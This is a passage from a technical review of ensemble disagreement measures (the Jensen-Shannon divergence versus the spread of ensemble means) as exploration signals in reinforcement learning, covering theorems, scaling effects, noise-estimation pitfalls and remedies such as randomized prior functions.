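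Discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, are a more demanding test. Here the SD measures the spread of the raw scores that the networks assign to the actions before turning them into probabilities. If one policy scores two actions 0 and 0 and another scores them 5 and 5, both choose each action half the time, so the JSD is zero, but the SD of the scores is 2.5. This difference does not affect what the agent does, but it might still help to detect an unfamiliar state.

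### How large is the difference?

Newer work continues to favour the variance. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses it to let a simulated car explore without a task, and compares it with two rewards based on prediction error. All three use the same features, data and training budget. The ensemble trains with a cross-entropy loss, which suggests its members predict probabilities over categories. If so, the JSD would be easy to compute, and such a system would be convenient for comparing the two measures.

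*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) shows that ensemble members can end up disagreeing very little when they learn from the same targets. Its ensemble estimates future rewards instead of next states. By the end of training in a maze, the variance between members was about 9 × 10⁻⁸, while a visit-count score was 3 × 10⁻⁴. The JSD might amplify such small differences by dividing them by the predicted noise, but it could not restore disagreement that training on the same targets had removed.

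The table shows what the main exploration experiments compared.

| Experiment | Disagreement measure | Main alternatives | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam and colleagues, chain | JSD | Rewards without planning | None, or one random state |
| Shyam and colleagues, robots | Jensen-Rényi, noise nearly constant | Variance of sampled trajectories, prediction error | Same everywhere |
| Pathak and colleagues | Variance of the means | Prediction error | Television, sticky actions |
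| Caron and colleagues, Mountain Car | JSD | Entropy of the mixture | Same everywhere, or varying |
| Joseph and colleagues | Variance of the means, CIG | Prediction error, rewards for visiting varied states | None, or triggered by the agent |

The large, repeated gaps in these experiments are between disagreement and scores that include noise, or between agents that plan and agents that do not. None of the experiments isolates the effect of choosing the JSD over the SD of the means. When the noise is the same everywhere, the two measures should usually rank states alike, so most of these experiments would probably have found little difference between them if they had included both.

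The MountainCar experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of how much a better measure could help where noise is a problem. When Hou, An and Du added random observations, switching from prediction error to ensemble variance raised coverage by about 48 percentage points, and a measure that ignored the noise completely could have added roughly another 30. The JSD might achieve some of that further gain, but the slowdown in the stochastic trap suggests it would not achieve all of it.

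## Whether ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty

Ensemble members are a sample of what one training procedure produces from different random starts, but using the SD of the means or the JSD to measure epistemic uncertainty treats them as a sample of the models that still fit the data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper about networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement is computed without explicitly comparing an input with the training inputs, so experiments must verify that it rises on unfamiliar inputs.

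Robin Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* examines the premise through an example about where data come from and two theorems about what ensembles measure.

### Two regions and a hidden bit

Suppose a world has two regions and a hidden bit *J*, which a fair coin has set to 0 or 1. In the first region, every observation is a new fair coin flip, independent of *J*. In the second, every observation equals *J*. A learner with data only from the first region has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about an observation in the second. All of it is epistemic, since someone who knew *J* would have none. More flips in the first region would leave this uncertainty unchanged, but a single observation in the second would remove it.

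Young uses this example to show that mutual information, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, contradicts a common definition of it as the uncertainty that disappears with more training data. The learner's uncertainty is entirely epistemic when measured by mutual information, but none of it would disappear with more training data. Whether data can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on where the data come from.

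An exploring agent can go to the second region, unlike a learner with a fixed source of data. If its ensemble represented the possibilities accurately, half the members would predict 0 there and half would predict 1. The JSD would then be 0.693 nats and the SD of the means would be 0.5. Both would be zero in the first region, so an agent following either measure would go to the second.

Young also analyses a noisy version, in which observations in the second region match *J* only 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.368 nats, and ten observations in the second region reduce it to less than 0.007 on average. By Young's bound, an agent that moved at random and reached that region once in 10,000 steps would still have at least a quarter of its initial uncertainty after 7,800 steps. The example is therefore a good argument for directed exploration, as long as the ensemble directs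 the agent to the second region.

### When every member learns to hedge

The first theorem describes ensembles whose disagreement disappears while the epistemic uncertainty remains. To illustrate it, Young trained eight small networks on the noisy version of the two regions. Every training example came from a new world with its own hidden bit. Each network received twelve flips from the first region and predicted one observation from the second.

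The flips contain no information about *J*, so predicting 0.5 minimises the average log loss, and all eight networks learned to do so. Their JSD, averaged over ten repetitions, fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, although the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. When every member predicts 0.5, the entropy split counts all 0.693 nats as noise, although only 0.325 nats are.

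The theorem assumes that there is a single best prediction, that the networks can represent it, and that training approaches it from every random initialization. Under these assumptions, any bounded, continuous measure of disagreement that is zero when the members agree must fall to zero. Such measures include the variance of the members' means and the JSD for discrete outcomes.

An ordinary ensemble of dynamics models does not meet these conditions where they matter most. It learns from one world with one value of *J*, and it has no examples from the second region until the agent goes there. The training loss doesn't depend on predictions in that region, so it gives the members no best prediction to converge on. The conditions may hold in places the agent has visited often, but the members should agree there anyway.

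The theorem is more relevant to an agent that first trains a model on many simulated worlds and then uses recent observations to infer which one it is in. Such a model learns to average over the worlds that fit the observations. Uncertainty about the current world is then part of each ensemble member's prediction and doesn't show up as disagreement between members.

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn from many synthetic tables of data and then make predictions about new tables. Networks trained independently still disagreed somewhat, even when they were larger. This disagreement reflects imperfect pretraining, and the researchers treat it separately from the uncertainty that comes from seeing only a few examples of the current task, which even a perfect network would have. An agent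 that used this disagreement to guide exploration could end up looking for flaws in its pretraining instead of gaps in its knowledge of the world.

### Disagreement inherited from the initial weights

The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which many solutions fit the data equally well. The model is linear, predicting $x^\top w$ from an input vector *x* and a weight vector *w*. It has more weights than training examples, and the outcomes have no noise. Each member starts from random weights with mean zero and standard deviation α, then trains by gradient descent until it fits the data exactly.

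The training steps only move the weights in directions that the training inputs span, so the rest of the random start survives. At a new input *x*, the variance of the members' predictions is

$$\alpha^2\,\|P_N x\|^2,\qquad P_N = I - X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X.$$

The rows of *X* are the training inputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying *x* by $P_N$ removes the part of *x* that is a combination of training inputs, and ‖·‖ is the length of what remains. For example, if the only training input is (1, 0) and the new input is (3, 4), then (0, 4) remains, with a squared length of 16. The variance is 16 if α is 1 and 0.16 if α is 0.1, although the agent has the same information in both cases.

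A Bayesian learner whose prior gives each weight a standard deviation of τ would have a variance of $\tau^2\|P_N x\|^2$. The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, whose size depends on the training settings. In Young's simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the variance of 256-member ensembles matched $\alpha^2\|P_N x\|^2$ with a median error of 1.9%, but it matched the Bayesian variance only when α equaled τ.

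However, this factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian learner. An agent that only seeks the highest variance would make the same choice for any α above zero.

This guarantee can fail when the data are noisy. Suppose a model of the original two-region world has a separate parameter for each region, the log-odds of observing a 1. In the second region, the parameter keeps its random initial value, and the JSD is about α²/8, or 0.00125 nats if α is 0.1. In the first region, members trained on bootstrap resamples of *n* coin flips have a JSD of about 1/(2*n*), whatever α is. The agent would watch about 400 useless flips before the second region scored higher. If α were 0.01, it would watch about 40,000. The SD of the predicted probabilities gives the same results. A small α preserves the ranking of the unvisited places but can rank all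 of them below a noisy place the agent already knows well.

Deep networks differ from the linear model in other ways. They learn their own features, and designers often add *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training. In the linear model, weight decay would gradually erase the part of the random start that the data do not constrain, so the members would come to agree on exactly those predictions that the data do not determine.

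In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study a model closer to a neural network. Each ensemble member has its own random hidden units, which outnumber the training examples, and learns only how to combine the units' outputs. They prove that the average of infinitely many members makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the average squared difference between one member's prediction and the wide model's.

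This variance measures how much a member's prediction would change if the member had many more hidden units, not how much it would change with more data. Dern and colleagues note that if the hidden units' outputs follow a Gaussian process, the ensemble variance is proportional to the variance of Gaussian process regression, so the ranking would again be right. This is not guaranteed for other distributions.

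### Larger networks disagree less

If wide networks all approach the same function, their disagreement should shrink as they get wider. Kirsch reports this effect in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025, first posted in 2024). Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing. When the hidden layers were made 128 times as wide, the average mutual information on the clothing fell from 0.228 to 0.110, while accuracy on the digits stayed at about 98%.

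Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many parts of itself, much like an ensemble. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, and its members' predictions would differ very little because each is already an average.

The ranking was affected less than the values. The probability that a picture of clothing scored higher than a digit rose slightly, from 82.4% to 84.8%. But Kirsch also cites earlier work in which similar networks, trained on colour photographs instead of digits, became significantly worse at detection as they grew.

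*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), a later paper, suggests a more favourable reading of the shrinkage. It divides the avoidable part of a model's loss in two. The visible part is how much higher a single model's loss is, on average, than the ensemble's, and it is zero when all members agree. The invisible part is the ensemble's remaining avoidable loss, including errors shared by all members, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

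The part of the error visible as disagreement and the part invisible to it both fall as models grow, but the invisible part falls faster. For Delphi, a model family with versions that differ only in random seed, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 53%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the error, even though disagreement itself shrinks. The size of this share depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss.

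Sharing part of the training reduces disagreement between ensemble members much more than size does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one small model, then split it into several that saw the remaining data in different orders. Their fitted curve implied that a split halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between independent models. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2025) used ensembles of 100 members that differed only in their last layer. In some experiments, the members' disagreement fell almost to zero after long training. An agent whose ensemble members share most of a network to save computation risks the same loss of disagreement.

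The type of network matters too. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring points, such as places on a road map. On eight datasets, ensembles did only marginally better than single networks, and the members made very similar predictions even when they started from different weights. Going from five members to ten barely helped.

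When these ensembles predicted traffic speeds, their total uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at places with training data. A Gaussian process on the same map became less certain further from the data, as it should. Vieira and colleagues link the problem to how these networks smooth information across neighbours. An agent that models interacting objects with such a network may therefore get a poor exploration signal from either measure.

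### When the predicted noise is wrong

Another weakness of the JSD is that it depends on the noise that the members predict. Training with the likelihood loss can make this predicted noise far too high, even where there is plenty of data. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022), a network trained on a sine curve with very little noise first learned roughly the best straight line and predicted enough noise to account for its errors.

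The fit was still poor after ten million updates because the likelihood loss neglects regions that a network already fits badly. A network trained on squared error fit the curve well after about 100,000 updates.

The same thing happened with data about a sliding object. The network effectively ignored some of the data by predicting high uncertainty for them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples were the most important ones because they contained non-trivial physical interactions. A curious robot should probably study exactly these kinds of events.

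The low-noise action in the earlier example had an SD of the means of 0.1, a noise of 0.05 and an information gain of 0.80 nats. If all the members predicted a noise of 0.5 instead, the JSD would be at most 0.02 nats, and the agent might ignore the action. The SD of the means would stay at 0.1. It can still fall indirectly, though, because members that all get stuck on the same poor fit also agree about the mean.

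In places without data, the loss does not constrain the predicted noise directly. On the map of five regions, the JSD was 1.58 nats in the narrow unvisited region, where the members correctly predicted a noise of 0.05. If they all predicted a noise of 5 instead, the JSD would fall to about 0.0025 nats and the region would rank last, though it would still rank second by the SD of the means.

This happens only if the members overestimate the noise together. If one member extrapolated to a noise estimate of 0.05 and another to 5, the difference would keep the region's JSD high. The danger is therefore greatest when all members share a bias, for instance because they are too simple to model collisions and treat them as noise. Underestimating the noise instead moves the JSD towards its maximum.

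### Repairing the noise estimates

Seitzer and colleagues propose a loss called β-NLL. It multiplies each example's likelihood loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing the update. The pull on the predicted mean becomes

$$\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

With β = 0, this is the ordinary likelihood loss. With β = 1, the network learns the mean as if the loss were the squared error, but still learns to predict noise. A value of 0.5 usually gave the best compromise. It lowered the root mean squared error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the sliding-object data, and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on data from a simulated robot arm that picks up objects.

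A better loss improves the fit where the agent has data, but elsewhere the predicted noise is still an extrapolation. Limits on the noise that the members may predict can help there. With a maximum of 1 in the example above, the JSD in the narrow region would be about 0.06 nats instead of 0.0025, enough to rank it above the noisy and quiet regions again. A minimum of 0.01 would remove the pointless disagreement between noises of 0.001 and 0.002. But if the maximum is lower than the real noise somewhere, the JSD will overrate that place. (The rescaling that Shyam and colleagues used is a stronger intervention, since it makes the noise nearly constant.)

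### Adding disagreement where there are no data

Bootstrap resampling makes ensemble members differ when the recorded outcomes vary, but it has little effect when the outcomes are all alike. Suppose a robot has never touched a block, so the block stays still in every recorded transition. The block then stays still in every resample too, and all members may learn to predict that blocks never move.

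Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection for agents that predict future rewards. If an agent has never received a reward, all the members of a bootstrapped ensemble may simply learn to predict zero everywhere. They suggest adding a fixed random function to each member:

$$\text{prediction of member } i = f_i(x) + p_i(x).$$

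Here $p_i$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $f_i$ is an ordinary network trained so that the sum fits the data. Where there are data, $f_i$ compensates for $p_i$ and the members agree. Elsewhere, the data don't determine how $f_i$ compensates, so the members' predictions tend to differ.

Osband and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with a normal prior and normal noise, this procedure produces exact samples from the posterior if it also adds noise to the training outcomes and penalises large weights in $f_i$ by the right amount. Weight decay is then no longer a problem, because it shrinks $f_i$ but not $p_i$.

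The designer still has to choose how large the random functions are. In Young's theorem, α fixes the equivalent quantity by accident, but here the choice is an explicit assumption about how much the unknown parts of the world might vary. Osband and colleagues tested the method on predicted rewards, not predicted next states, though they note that it might also apply to learned models. Adding random functions to the means would not correct the predicted noise, so the JSD would still need limits on that noise.

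One could also reward members directly for disagreeing. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, disagreement increased at every model size, but the individual members became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble's loss. Most of the extra disagreement came from errors that the members would not otherwise have made.

### Is a good ranking enough?

If an agent always goes to the highest-scoring place, disagreement can guide it even when the value in nats is wrong, as long as the most informative places score highest. There is some evidence that disagreement can rank places this way. In the larger public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, ensemble disagreement predicted a model's distance from a reference model better than the entropy of a single model's prediction did.

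The scale of the disagreement matters if the agent adds its intrinsic reward to a task reward. If wider networks halve the disagreement, they also halve the weight of exploration unless the designer raises η. Standardising the intrinsic reward corrects the scale but not the ranking.

JSD can also rank cases poorly. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated a setting in which human reviewers can check only some of the classifiers' decisions. Reviewing the 10% of cases with the highest JSD found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than reviewing the 10% with the highest entropy of the averaged prediction.

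This result is less relevant to exploration than it seems, because many errors occur on inherently ambiguous cases, which deserve a reviewer's attention even if a model could learn nothing from them. The strong correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates in the 2024 benchmark of image classifiers is a more direct concern, since it suggests that ensemble disagreement may partly reflect noise in the data.

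For an exploring agent, a disagreement score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. If the score is too high for a place, the agent goes there and collects data, and the score usually falls. If all members wrongly agree about a place, the agent has no reason to go there, so it may never collect the data that would correct them. Occasional random exploration offers some protection against this.

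A designer can check in advance for regions where the ensemble's members agree but are wrong by removing one familiar region from the training data, training a new ensemble, and comparing its disagreement there with its actual errors. If the errors are large and the disagreement is small, the agent would probably have failed to explore that region. Calculating both the SD of the means and the JSD would show whether the predicted noise is the cause, since only the JSD should then be low.
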